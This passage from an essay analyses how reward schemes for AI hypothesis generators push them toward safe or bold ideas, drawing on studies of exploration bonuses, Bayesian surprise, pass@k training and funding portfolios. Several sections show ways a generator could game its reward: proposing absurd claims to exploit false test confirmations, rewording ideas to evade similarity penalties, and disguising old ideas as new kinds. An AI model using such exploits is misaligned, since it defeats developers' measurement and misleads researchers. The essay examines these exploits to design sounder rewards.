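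Giving the bonus only after a success means hopeless ideas earn nothing, but the bonus then has to exceed 15 times the base reward. A bonus that large makes errors in testing more harmful. If the test wrongly confirmed 5% of false hypotheses, a hopeless idea would earn an average reward of 0.8, about as much as a safe one.

Group-relative training can also cancel a success-only bonus, because dividing by the batch's standard deviation greatly shrinks a rare, large reward. In the earlier example, with batches of eight safe and eight bold ideas, a bold idea's average score never rises above about −0.45, however large the bonus. Song and colleagues add their bonus after the division, so it isn't shrunk.

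A temporary exploration bonus can prevent drift when the reward registers the full value of every result, but it only delays drift when the reward registers just success or failure. In the first case, bold ideas earn 2 on average, compared with 0.8 for safe ones, but the generator may abandon them before one succeeds. The bonus can keep them in the batch until then. In the second case, bold ideas still earn 0.05 on average however many successes the generator has seen, so drift resumes once the bonus ends. The developer would have to keep the bonus indefinitely, which amounts to changing the reward.

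Even as a temporary measure, a count-based bonus has to start high. A bold kind of idea has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. By the twentieth try, √(1/N) has fallen to 0.22, so for the bonus to still be worth 0.75, it has to start at about 3.4, over four times what a safe hypothesis earns. Every hopeless kind of idea gets the same bonus, so for its first 17 tries it would earn more than a safe kind that has already been tried many times. If there are many hopeless kinds for each promising one, most of the testing budget goes to the hopeless ones.

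### Surprise favours the moderately unlikely

A surprise bonus looks like a better way to pay for boldness, because its size depends on how improbable the hypothesis was. But a hypothesis with a small chance of success rarely collects it. If the test is decisive and p is accurate, the average bonus is −p log₂ p:

| Prior probability | Bonus after a success (bits) | Average bonus (bits) |
|---|---|---|
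| 95% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 80% (safe hypothesis) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 37% | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| 5% (bold hypothesis) | 4.32 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.07 |

The average bonus peaks at a prior of 1/e, about 37%. It is lower than the expected information in the earlier table because a surprising failure gets no bonus. Rewarding a generator this way would favor hypotheses that are somewhat less likely than not, which may be a reasonable aim, but would do little to encourage long shots. In the running example, the safe hypothesis gets a higher average bonus than the bold one (0.26 against 0.22) and a higher average success reward, so no weight on the bonus can put the bold one ahead.

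A steeper reward would treat the two hypotheses equally. If a success earned 1/p, as in a bet at fair odds, the bold hypothesis would earn 20 one time in twenty and the safe one 1.25 four times in five, so both would average 1. A generator could then average more than 1 only by judging hypotheses better than the people who supplied p. If it found hypotheses that they gave a 5% chance but that succeeded 10% of the time, it would average 2.

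Both rewards depend on only true hypotheses passing the test. Suppose again that the test wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses, and that the generator proposes a false hypothesis that people give one chance in a thousand of being true. Each false confirmation earns about 10 bits, so the proposal earns 0.5 bits on average, nearly the most that any hypothesis can average under a decisive test. If people give it one chance in a million, the average rises to 1.0. The generator's best strategy is then to propose absurd claims and collect rewards when the test wrongly confirms them. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined robot that is rewarded for seeing things it can't predict and so never stops watching static.

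The usual reply is to reward the change in belief rather than the improbability of the result, since someone who knows the test is fallible will barely change their mind when it confirms an absurd claim. With the imperfect test described earlier, which confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, a success raises the probability of a one-in-a-thousand claim only to 1.6%. This approach also delays the reward for the bold hypothesis, which one success raises only to 46% and a second to 93%. A developer who rewards only claims that people end up believing would therefore have to fund replications first.

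### Searching for changes of mind

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system on this principle. It receives a dataset and no research question, and looks for findings that change a language model's mind. It handles each hypothesis in four steps:

1. The system asks a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results. The share of "true" answers gives the prior belief.
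2. Other copies of the model write and run an analysis of the data.
3. The system shows the model the results and asks 30 more times.
4. It pools the two sets of answers into a posterior belief and measures the distance between prior and posterior. This distance is the Bayesian surprise.

Both beliefs are probability distributions over how likely the hypothesis is to hold. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. If the model answers "true" k₁ times before seeing the results and k₂ times afterwards, its average belief moves from (1 + k₁)/32 to (1 + k₁ + k₂)/62. Agarwal and colleagues count the surprise only if that average reaches or crosses 50%.

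They pool the answers with a formula because the model did not weigh old and new evidence itself. GPT-4o was initially 96% confident that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its confidence was 51%, as though its initial confidence had no effect.

During the search, a hypothesis earns 1 if belief crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so the rule can reward noise. A hypothesis that gets 16 "true" answers before the results and 13 after them moves from 53% to 48% and earns as much as a complete reversal. Part of such a shift may be chance, because the model's answers vary from one request to the next. A hypothesis that gets only one "true" answer beforehand needs at least 29 out of 30 afterwards. The rule therefore makes the reward easier to earn for hypotheses the model is undecided about than for those it considers unlikely.

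The search grows a tree in which each hypothesis builds on earlier ones. To choose a branch, it adds a count-based bonus to the branch's record:

priority = share of surprises in the branch + C × √(2 log(visits to the parent) ÷ visits to the branch)

The constant C sets how much weight the search gives to rarely explored branches. Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. The system found 5% to 29% more surprises than the other search methods they tried, and it found the most surprises in 17 of the 21 datasets.

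One of those other methods is the same search with C set to zero, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of the count bonus. With GPT-4o, the search did better with the bonus. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the two versions did equally well. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that o4-mini repeats itself less, which would make the bonus less useful.

A hypothesis that surprises a language model may not surprise people, so they also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects. The table compares Bayesian surprise with three other rewards, each obtained by simply asking the model about the hypothesis.

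| Reward that guided the search | Findings that also surprised people | People's rating for interest (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 |
| The model says it is surprised | 11% | 0.76 |
| The model says it is interested | 15% | 0.74 |
| The model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 |

Measuring a change in belief clearly worked better than asking for an opinion. But people found the surprising hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. Many of the surprises may also have been minor. The raters assessed 20 hypotheses in about 20 minutes, and some knew little about the subject.

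The surprises came more often from hypotheses that the model had believed and the data failed to support than from hypotheses it had doubted and the data supported. Such failures can be informative, but a weak test also produces them. A plausible claim about a small subgroup will often look unsupported just because there are too few cases. If developers trained a generator on this reward, it might learn to propose such claims. Agarwal and colleagues used the reward only to guide a search and left the model itself unchanged, so their results don't show whether training would have this effect. Two of them checked 175 analyses from one dataset and judged about 98% valid. This suggests that ordinary errors were rare, but not that a generator trained on the reward would find no weaknesses to exploit.

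During training, a generator could also collect the same reward repeatedly, because a fixed judge with no record of earlier findings would rate a result as equally surprising the first time and the tenth. Agarwal and colleagues merge duplicates once, after the search has ended, but in training the developer would have to remove them before giving the reward.

### New words for the same idea

The Stanford team whose generator converged on two ideas tried three remedies, all on the mathematics task. Si and colleagues describe them as preliminary attempts:

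- They added a random selection of tested ideas from the previous round to the generator's prompt. The rewards did not clearly improve in the early rounds.
- They paid a bonus for length, up to 0.3, because the generator's reasoning had been getting shorter. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise.
- They subtracted a penalty for similarity to the previous round's ideas. Similarity stayed level and the reward for test results rose, though not markedly faster than without the penalty.

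Si and colleagues stopped all three runs early, so they could have missed a slower benefit. Their experiments also don't show whether any remedy would have prevented the collapse onto two ideas, because they had counted those ideas on the pre-training task.

The average reward on this task rose by 0.09 over the entire original run. A generator could gain more than three times that from the length bonus just by writing more.

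The similarity penalty compared words using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. "Replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm" and "swap RMSNorm for LayerNorm" describe the same idea but share only two of six words, so they score 0.33. "Average the parameters over training" and "average the gradients over training" describe different methods but score 0.67. A generator can lower such a penalty by rephrasing, so steady similarity scores are weak evidence that it is still exploring.

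During the team's evolutionary search, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed a similar bonus to improve the mathematics model. It added up to 0.15 to an answer's reward if the answer shared few words with the other answers to the same question, whether or not it was right. The model trained this way reached 19.2% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified recipe. One run isn't enough to establish why accuracy was lower, but the bonus did reward wrong answers for being unusual.

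Entropy bonuses have the same weakness, since a model can be very uncertain about which words to use while describing a single method. Zou and colleagues tested one on their generators of software changes. At the end of the runs on the pre-training leaderboard, the most common family of methods made up 63% of proposals with the bonus and 61% without it, averaged over five runs. Four other techniques that adjust training token by token left that share between 54% and 64%.

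The entropy bonus did better on the company's recommender system. The most common family's share was 43%, close to its level before reinforcement learning, while ordinary training raised it to 50%. But the generator was less accurate than after ordinary training. At least one of its eight proposals belonged to the correct family in 86% of cases, compared with 95%.

### Counting answers

Song and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by counting final answers to mathematics questions. A program can tell that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. Even with many attempts, the models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so answers repeated often enough for the counts to be informative.

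Song and colleagues had found that ordinary training narrows a model's answers even to questions it has never solved. A batch with no right answers produces no update of its own, so they infer that the tendency to concentrate on one answer spreads from the solved questions to the rest. Eventually, the trained models had solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained models had with the same number of attempts.

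The plain count bonus helped the models solve more questions during training, but it didn't reliably improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus led the models to repeat wrong answers too often. One attempt is enough to rule out a wrong answer to a mathematics question, yet the bonus for giving that answer a second time is still 0.71.

They fix this by subtracting a constant, such as 0.5, from the bonus. With 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for answers it has given more than four times. They switch the bonus off when every answer in a batch is right, because it would otherwise penalise the model for repeating a correct answer.

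They tested this version, and a bonus that penalises repetition within a batch, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three runs, both methods beat ordinary training on nearly every measure, from one attempt per question to 32. The exception was one model trained with the count bonus, which did worse on single attempts early in training but much better with 32 attempts.

A model could earn the bonus by doing its usual reasoning and then writing an odd final answer. To prevent this, Song and colleagues left the final answer out of the update, so that training changed only the reasoning that led to it.

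This success is hard to transfer from mathematics to hypotheses for two reasons. First, a wrong answer can be ruled out once it is checked, but one failed test doesn't rule out a whole kind of hypothesis. A penalty that begins after four tries would usually make the generator abandon a bold kind before its first success, since four tries all fail 81% of the time in the running example. Second, hypotheses have no standard form that would let a program recognise when two are the same. If the program counts each rewording as new, N stays at 1 and the bonus never shrinks.

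### Correcting for the family of methods

Zou and colleagues deal with the second difficulty by sorting proposals into a few families of methods. Their correction, which they call SPOD, works against whatever advantage a family usually has:

1. Label each proposal with its family, such as optimizer or attention mechanism.
2. Estimate each family's average reward from a fixed set of past ideas, and express it as a number φ of standard deviations above or below the average of all the families.
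3. From each new proposal's reward, subtract β × s × φ, where s is the standard deviation of rewards in the batch and β sets the strength (1 in their experiments).
4. Exempt the best proposal from each family in the batch, which keeps its original reward.

Suppose attention ideas usually earn 0.7, architecture ideas 0.5 and optimizer ideas 0.3. Then φ is about 1.22 for attention, 0 for architecture and −1.22 for optimizers. In a batch of five, the correction has these effects:

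| Proposal | Original reward | Correction | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best | 0.70 | exempt | 0.70 |
| Attention, second | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.51 |
| Architecture | 0.55 | exempt | 0.55 |
| Optimizer, best | 0.45 | exempt | 0.45 |
| Optimizer, second | 0.40 | +0.14 | 0.54 |

The best attention idea keeps its lead, but a second attention idea no longer beats everything else in the batch, as Zou and colleagues intended. Oddly, the exemption also lets the weaker optimizer idea overtake the better one, because the correction raises rewards in a low-reward family, but the formula as written doesn't apply that increase to the family's best member. A family with only one proposal in the batch gets no increase.

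The exemption nevertheless improved results in their tests on the leaderboard data. In one run, the correction produced at least one proposal from a correct family in 83% of situations without the exemption and 91% with it.

Over five runs on the same data, the correction as a whole did much better than ordinary training:

| Average of five runs | Ordinary training | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
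| Share of the most common family | 61% | 36% |
| Number of families among eight proposals | 3.05 | 3.76 |
| Situations with a correct family among the eight | 72% | 87% |
| Situations where the top-ranked proposal is from a correct family | 30% | 40% |

The last improvement is the least certain, because ordinary training did better in two of the five runs. The test set is also small, and a proposal from the right family isn't necessarily good.

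The recommender system provides a more demanding test, because a proposal succeeded only if it reduced the system's loss when carried out. The correction raised the top proposal's success rate from 68% to 69%, and the chance that at least one of the top three succeeded from 79% to 83%. The larger gain with three tries makes sense, since variety should help more when there are more tries, but Zou and colleagues report neither the number of trials nor margins of error for these figures. They also credit the correction with a further 4.2% gain in how often the live system's recommendations included the right items over repeated rounds of improvement.

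The family labels don't need to be very accurate. When Zou and colleagues gave 40% of the ideas a wrong label, the most common family still made up only 36% of the proposals. At 80%, where labels for five families are no better than random, the correction no longer helped, and with every label wrong the outcome was worse than with no correction. The correction worked well with two to eight families but had almost no effect with 184, probably because so few past ideas fell into each one.

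A family's higher rewards may, however, reflect better ideas, and the correction reduces them whether or not they are deserved. Suppose a batch is split evenly between two families, safe and bold hypotheses, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Leaving the exemptions aside, the correction subtracts about 0.49 from the reward for each safe hypothesis and adds about 0.49 for each bold one. The safe average becomes 0.31 and the bold average 0.54, which reverses their order. This has the same effect as giving every hypothesis labelled "bold" a bonus of 0.99 whatever its result, even if the idea is hopeless.

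The method also needs past results for every family. An untried kind of idea has no usual reward to correct for, and a labelling program with five categories would put it in the closest one. The correction can therefore keep a generator from neglecting known families, but it doesn't specifically reward ideas outside them.

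## Rewarding a set of hypotheses together

Exploration bonuses adjust the reward of one proposal at a time. A portfolio-level reward is a single number for a whole set of proposals, such as the value of the best one. Each proposal then gets credit for what it adds to the set:

credit = value of the set with the proposal − value of the set without it

Suppose a laboratory tests four hypotheses that turn out to be worth 40, 1, 1 and 0. It scores the set by its best member and rewards each hypothesis by how much the score would fall without it. The set scores 40 but would score 1 without the best hypothesis, which therefore earns 39. The others earn nothing, because removing any one of them leaves the score at 40. A duplicate earns nothing for the same reason. This rule therefore corrects for crowding, which ordinary outcome-based rewards fail to do and Kitcher's division of labour depends on.

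The rule can penalize duplicates too heavily. If two copies of one idea are both worth 40, removing either one leaves the set's value unchanged, so neither copy is rewarded and the generator gets no credit for the discovery. Training methods can avoid this by averaging the credit over many smaller sets.

### Sixteen safe ideas or sixteen bold ones

In the running example, sixteen independent bold hypotheses have a 56% chance of at least one success, so the best of them is worth 22.4 on average. The best of sixteen safe hypotheses is almost always worth 1. The table shows the same comparison for the rewards that earlier favored safe hypotheses over bold ones.

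| Reward for each result | One safe | One bold | Best of 16 safe | Best of 16 bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 0.8 | 2 | 1.0 | 22.4 |
| Full value, capped at 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Square root of the value | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Full value, but the reward window catches one bold success in five | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

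Scoring a set of hypotheses only by its best result offsets the push toward safe hypotheses from a capped reward, a square-root reward or a short reward window. A cap then favours safe hypotheses only if it is below about 1.8, rather than 16, because sixteen safe successes are worth no more than one.

A success-or-failure reward still favours safe hypotheses. When a set is scored by whether any of its hypotheses succeeded, the safe set earns nearly 100% and the bold set 56%, and the safe set scores higher at every set size. Combining the scores of individual results can't recover how valuable each result was if those scores leave it out.

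Those figures assume that the safe hypotheses succeed or fail independently. If they are near-copies that succeed or fail together, a safe set of any size has an 80% chance of at least one success. A bold set is then more likely to produce a success once it has at least 32 hypotheses. A mixed set does better than either. For example, one safe hypothesis and fifteen bold ones have a 91% chance of a success. Adding a bold hypothesis to a single safe one raises the chance by one percentage point, while adding a near-copy doesn't raise it.

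Marginal credit also changes how ideas score within a batch. In the earlier example of eight safe and eight bold ideas, with rewards equal to full value, dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave bold ideas an average score of −0.46. If each idea is instead rewarded for its marginal contribution to the batch's best result, bold ideas receive 1.36 on average and safe ones almost nothing. After the division, the bold average is still slightly positive, at +0.07. Batches without a bold success, which pushed the generator toward safe ideas under full-value rewards, now have almost no effect, because they nearly always contain several safe successes and removing any one of them would leave the best result unchanged.

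Counting only the best result gives no credit for a second discovery. On average, sixteen bold hypotheses have a total value of 32 but score 22.4, so the score omits 30% of their value. Ignoring the additional successes is reasonable if they are rival solutions to one problem, but wrong if they are separate discoveries.

Ignoring the failures is easier to justify. As Franzoni and Stephan point out, investments can lose money, but most failed research leaves knowledge unchanged. The funder loses what it spent on the test and rarely more. Some failures do more damage, for example when research harms patients, and a reward based on the best result would not account for it.

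### Training on the best of k

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to train a model directly on the best of k attempts, where k can be any number up to the size of the batch. Their method replaces each attempt's reward in three steps:

1. Take every possible group of k attempts from the batch.
2. For each group that contains the attempt, subtract the best reward among the other members from the best reward in the whole group.
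3. Add up these differences and divide by the total number of groups.

A shortcut that sorts the rewards gives the same answer without listing the groups. The table applies the method to the earlier toy batch of four ideas.

| Reward | Credit with k = 2 | Credit with k = 3 | Credit with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (crash) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

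As k grows, more of the credit goes to the best idea. The idea that reached 40%, which was worse than the unmodified recipe, gets no credit once k reaches 3.

Averaging over groups also reduces the problem with copies. In a batch of 16 with k set to 8, a lone success worth 40 earns 20, while two copies of it earn about 10.7 each, so they roughly share the credit. With k at 16, the copies would earn nothing. The method uses only the rewards, though, so it would treat two unrelated discoveries of equal value the same way.

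Walder and Karkhanis illustrate the effect on risk with a simple model that picks a number. The reward rises as the number approaches 1 and drops to zero above 1. The model can choose where to aim but not how widely its attempts scatter. The larger k is, the closer to 1 it should aim, because more attempts can overshoot as long as one lands just below 1.

They then trained language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, taking 16 attempts at each question. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions the models solved after ordinary training (k = 1) and after training with k = 8.

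| Model and task | One attempt, k = 1 | One attempt, k = 8 | 16 attempts, k = 1 | 16 attempts, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2, visual puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |

On mathematics and programming, the models lost a little accuracy on single attempts but gained more than that over sixteen attempts. In one experiment, starting with k at 8 and switching to 1 partway through training produced a model that was better over several attempts and no worse on one.

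The effect was much larger on the puzzles, which come from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. With ordinary training, Gemma 2 solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% when k was 8. With an entropy bonus, it solved 25% at the best of the several strengths Walder and Karkhanis tried. With a related method that always sets k to the batch size, it solved 22%. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this method's lower result to noisier updates, since a batch of 16 contains only one group of 16 but 12,870 groups of 8.

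Part of the gain may come from training shifting effort from easy puzzles to hard ones, rather than from variety. With right-or-wrong rewards and k at 8, a puzzle that the model solves in ten or more of its 16 attempts produces no credit, because every group of eight attempts contains at least two right answers, so no single one changes the group's reward. A generator that answers the same open-ended prompt at every step has no easy and hard questions to shift between, so it would miss that benefit.

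The best value of k was usually the number of attempts the model would get later, or the closest value tested. A developer would therefore want to set k to the number of proposals that users have the resources to test. If many laboratories share a generator, k would be the total number they can test among them.

### Weighting the top of each batch

An older approach is to learn only from the most successful attempts. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to find the formula behind a set of data points. The network proposed a batch of formulas, and a program rewarded each one according to how well it fitted the data. The researchers updated the network using only the top fraction of the batch, and each formula's credit was its reward minus the lowest reward in that fraction.

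They tested the method on 12 standard formulas, with 100 runs for each and 2 million proposals per run. It found the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the same network trained to maximize average reward. For one polynomial, the rates were 100% and 1%.

Petersen and colleagues compared the rewards in detail for another of the formulas, the square root of x. By the end of training, the network trained on average reward had a higher average than the one trained on the top fraction, but its best formula was worse. Its best results had levelled off early, much as in the Stanford generator's runs.

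In the running example, the top 5% of bold results are worth 40 on average and the top 5% of safe results are worth 1. With a success-or-failure reward, both are worth 1, so even this method gives no reason to prefer bold ideas. It does stop rewarding safe ideas once more than 5% of the batch succeeds, because the lowest reward in the top 5% is then also 1 and every credit is zero.

TTT-Discover's objective gives more weight to high rewards without discarding the rest. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* measures the separate effects of this objective and of building on earlier solutions by removing each in turn on one task. The task was to write a fast program for an Nvidia processor, and the best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

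| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-weighted, weight adjusted during training | yes | 1,203 |
| Top-weighted, fixed weight | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Top-weighted, weight adjusted during training | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training | no | 5,352 |

Training on average reward barely improved on search without training, while the top-weighted objective cut the time by about 40%. But the choice of objective made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. The generator that Si and colleagues trained always started from the original recipe, so a new objective alone might not have raised its highest reward. The comparisons come from single runs on one task, and the paper acknowledges that more tuning could have improved the weaker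 versions.

The method has only been used with rewards that vary continuously, such as running time. The paper's main suggestion for future work is to extend it to rare or yes-or-no successes. A laboratory experiment that either works or doesn't would be one example.

### Keeping the best idea of each kind

To build on earlier solutions, a system has to store them. TTT-Discover chooses its next starting point from a buffer of past solutions, using three considerations:

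- The best result so far from that starting point counts in its favour. Earlier methods used the average, which would penalise a starting point for its failures.
- A solution that ranks high in the buffer gets priority, because good solutions tend to lead to better ones.
- Solutions that the system has seldom tried get a bonus, which keeps it from returning to the same few.

The buffer has no places reserved for different kinds of solution, so one successful family can still fill it. An archive with one place per kind prevents this. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this general approach quality-diversity search.

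Such an archive can also be used to reward the whole set of ideas. The archive's value is the sum of the best scores of each kind, and a new proposal earns whatever it adds to that sum. Suppose the best attention idea so far scores 0.70, the best architecture idea 0.55 and the best optimizer idea 0.45. A new attention idea that scores 0.68 earns nothing, while an optimizer idea that scores 0.54 earns 0.09. If only the best idea overall counted, neither would earn anything.

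Unlike best-of-k, this rule counts separate discoveries separately. It also depends heavily on how the developer defines the kinds. The first idea of a new kind earns its full value, so a generator could increase its reward by superficially changing old ideas to get the labelling program to misclassify them as a new kind. The generator also keeps earning credit for small improvements within a kind that has no good ideas.

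The evidence for all these methods comes from tasks where a computer can score an attempt quickly. Walder and Karkhanis used mathematics, programming and puzzles, and Petersen and colleagues used formulas with known answers. TTT-Discover used mathematics, programming and one biology problem, removing measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells. None of these experiments trained a generator to propose research ideas. Si and colleagues did apply evolutionary search to research ideas, but they did not train the model.

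In biology, the score on a standard benchmark rose from 0.64 to 0.71 on one dataset. Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the result for the paper, cautioned that better scores on such measures may not lead to new biological insights.

### Lucky winners

A serious objection to rewarding a set of ideas for its best result is that the best result is often partly luck. Suppose 16 ideas are equally good, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the idea with the highest score will look 1.8 standard deviations better than it is. With 100 ideas the overestimate is 2.5 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. Training on average reward doesn't have this problem, because errors in both directions cancel out.

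The exaggeration also gives the generator a bad incentive. If tests of one kind of idea are three times as noisy as tests of another, the best of 16 looks 5.3 units better than it is, instead of 1.8. A generator trained on the best of 16 would then learn to propose the noisier kind, even if the ideas were no better. This is similar to the noisy-TV problem, but it can happen even if the developer never rewards surprise.

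TTT-Discover faced noisy measurements in a competition to write fast code for an AMD processor. Running times varied between machines with the same processor, so the team chose and timed its programs separately on three machines. A different program was best on each machine, and none was significantly faster than the best human entry.

Testing the winner again and using only the second result as its reward removes the exaggeration on average, because the error in the second test is independent of the error in the first. For a batch of 16 ideas, this takes one extra test, about 6% more. Averaging four tests of every idea would take 48 extra tests and only halve the exaggeration.

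To calculate marginal credit, the developer has to retest both the winner and the runner-up, because the credit compares their results. The runner-up of 16 equally good ideas also looks about 1.3 standard deviations too good, so if only the winner is retested, its credit will be too low by that amount. The developer uses the first results to rank the ideas and the second to calculate the credit.

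Retesting also adds few tests when successes are rare. The imperfect test from earlier confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. Among 16 bold hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of being true, it confirms 1.4 on average, and more than half of those are false. Retesting the confirmed hypotheses adds about 9% to the number of tests and cuts the share of them that are false to 7%, but it also rejects a fifth of the true ones that passed the first time. Among 16 safe hypotheses, about 10 would pass and need a second test.

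The delay from a second test can be a much bigger burden than the extra test itself. If a trial takes three years, a second one doubles the wait, and the reward may come after the reward window has closed. A second test also removes only errors that change from one test to the next. If a program happens to suit one machine, timing it again on that machine will overstate its speed again. The biology result avoided this problem because the team trained on data from one tissue and reported scores on two other datasets.

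Methods that keep an archive need to retest ideas more than other methods do, because an idea with a luckily high score stays in the archive and blocks better ideas that were scored accurately. Petersen and colleagues found something similar when they added random errors to the rewards for one formula. Their own method, which takes the top fraction of a fresh batch each time, kept finding the formula even when the errors were large. With the errors added, a rival method that trained on a stored list of the best formulas so far depended much more on luck.

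### How funders choose portfolios

Funding agencies also choose sets of projects, and some have tried to make room for bold ones. They mostly do this by favoring proposals that some reviewers love and others hate, hoping these are more likely to be breakthroughs than proposals everyone finds acceptable. But they still judge each proposal separately, so they could fund ten versions of the same controversial idea.

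Scientists seem to like the approach. For *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader showed biomedical researchers summaries of real projects with invented review scores, from 1 (best) to 9, and asked them to rank the projects for funding. The researchers accepted an average score 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the scores' variance. At that rate, a proposal that half the reviewers scored 3 and half scored 7 is about as attractive as one that everybody scored 4.6. The preference for variance was stronger among researchers who worked close to the proposal's subject.

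In a second experiment, other participants chose a portfolio of projects and then learned that their budget had changed. They tended to cut projects that divided reviewers when the budget shrank, but did not add noticeably more of them when it grew. Extra money alone might do little to make a portfolio bolder. The reviewers' scores were invented, so neither experiment can show whether divisive projects turn out better.

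People can also be cautious when rewards favour risk. Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2022), in *The Risk of Caution*, found that most participants chose safer projects even when financial rewards favoured high-risk ones. Participants with a greater tolerance for risk chose more of the projects that could lead to breakthroughs. A hypothesis generator, which has no dislike of risk, might respond more readily to such rewards.

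ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, gives its programme directors wide discretion over what to fund. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency considers how much each project could contribute if it succeeded, and does not strictly follow reviewers' rankings. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney compared the directors' choices with what ordinary peer review would have selected. The directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. According to the version of the paper in MIT's archive, the preference was strongest when at least one reviewer thought highly of the proposal.

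These choices did not significantly reduce short-term project performance. That is encouraging, but the benefits of bold projects would mostly come later. The directors also used their own judgement, so their record doesn't show that disagreement alone is a useful signal.

A golden ticket applies this idea by letting one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. He compared several ways of choosing which papers to rescue, with the number rescued each year set at 10% of the number accepted. He measured each paper's success by its citation percentile among that year's submissions, using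 citations over two years.

| How to choose the papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 points higher |
| Highest single score | 5.6 points higher |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 points higher (not a clear difference) |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | 1.1 points lower (not a clear difference) |

Choosing by average score beat choosing by a lone supporter by 7.75 points. A reviewer's enthusiasm made no clear difference among papers with the same average score. This may be partly because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high by luck, as with the best of 16 ideas.

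The study used reviewers' scores rather than actual golden tickets, and a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. The measure also gives little extra credit for breakthroughs, because on a percentile scale the most cited paper of the year scores only about twice as much as the median one. In the running example, a bold success is worth 40 times as much as a safe one, so a rule that found more bold successes could look no better than a lottery by this measure.
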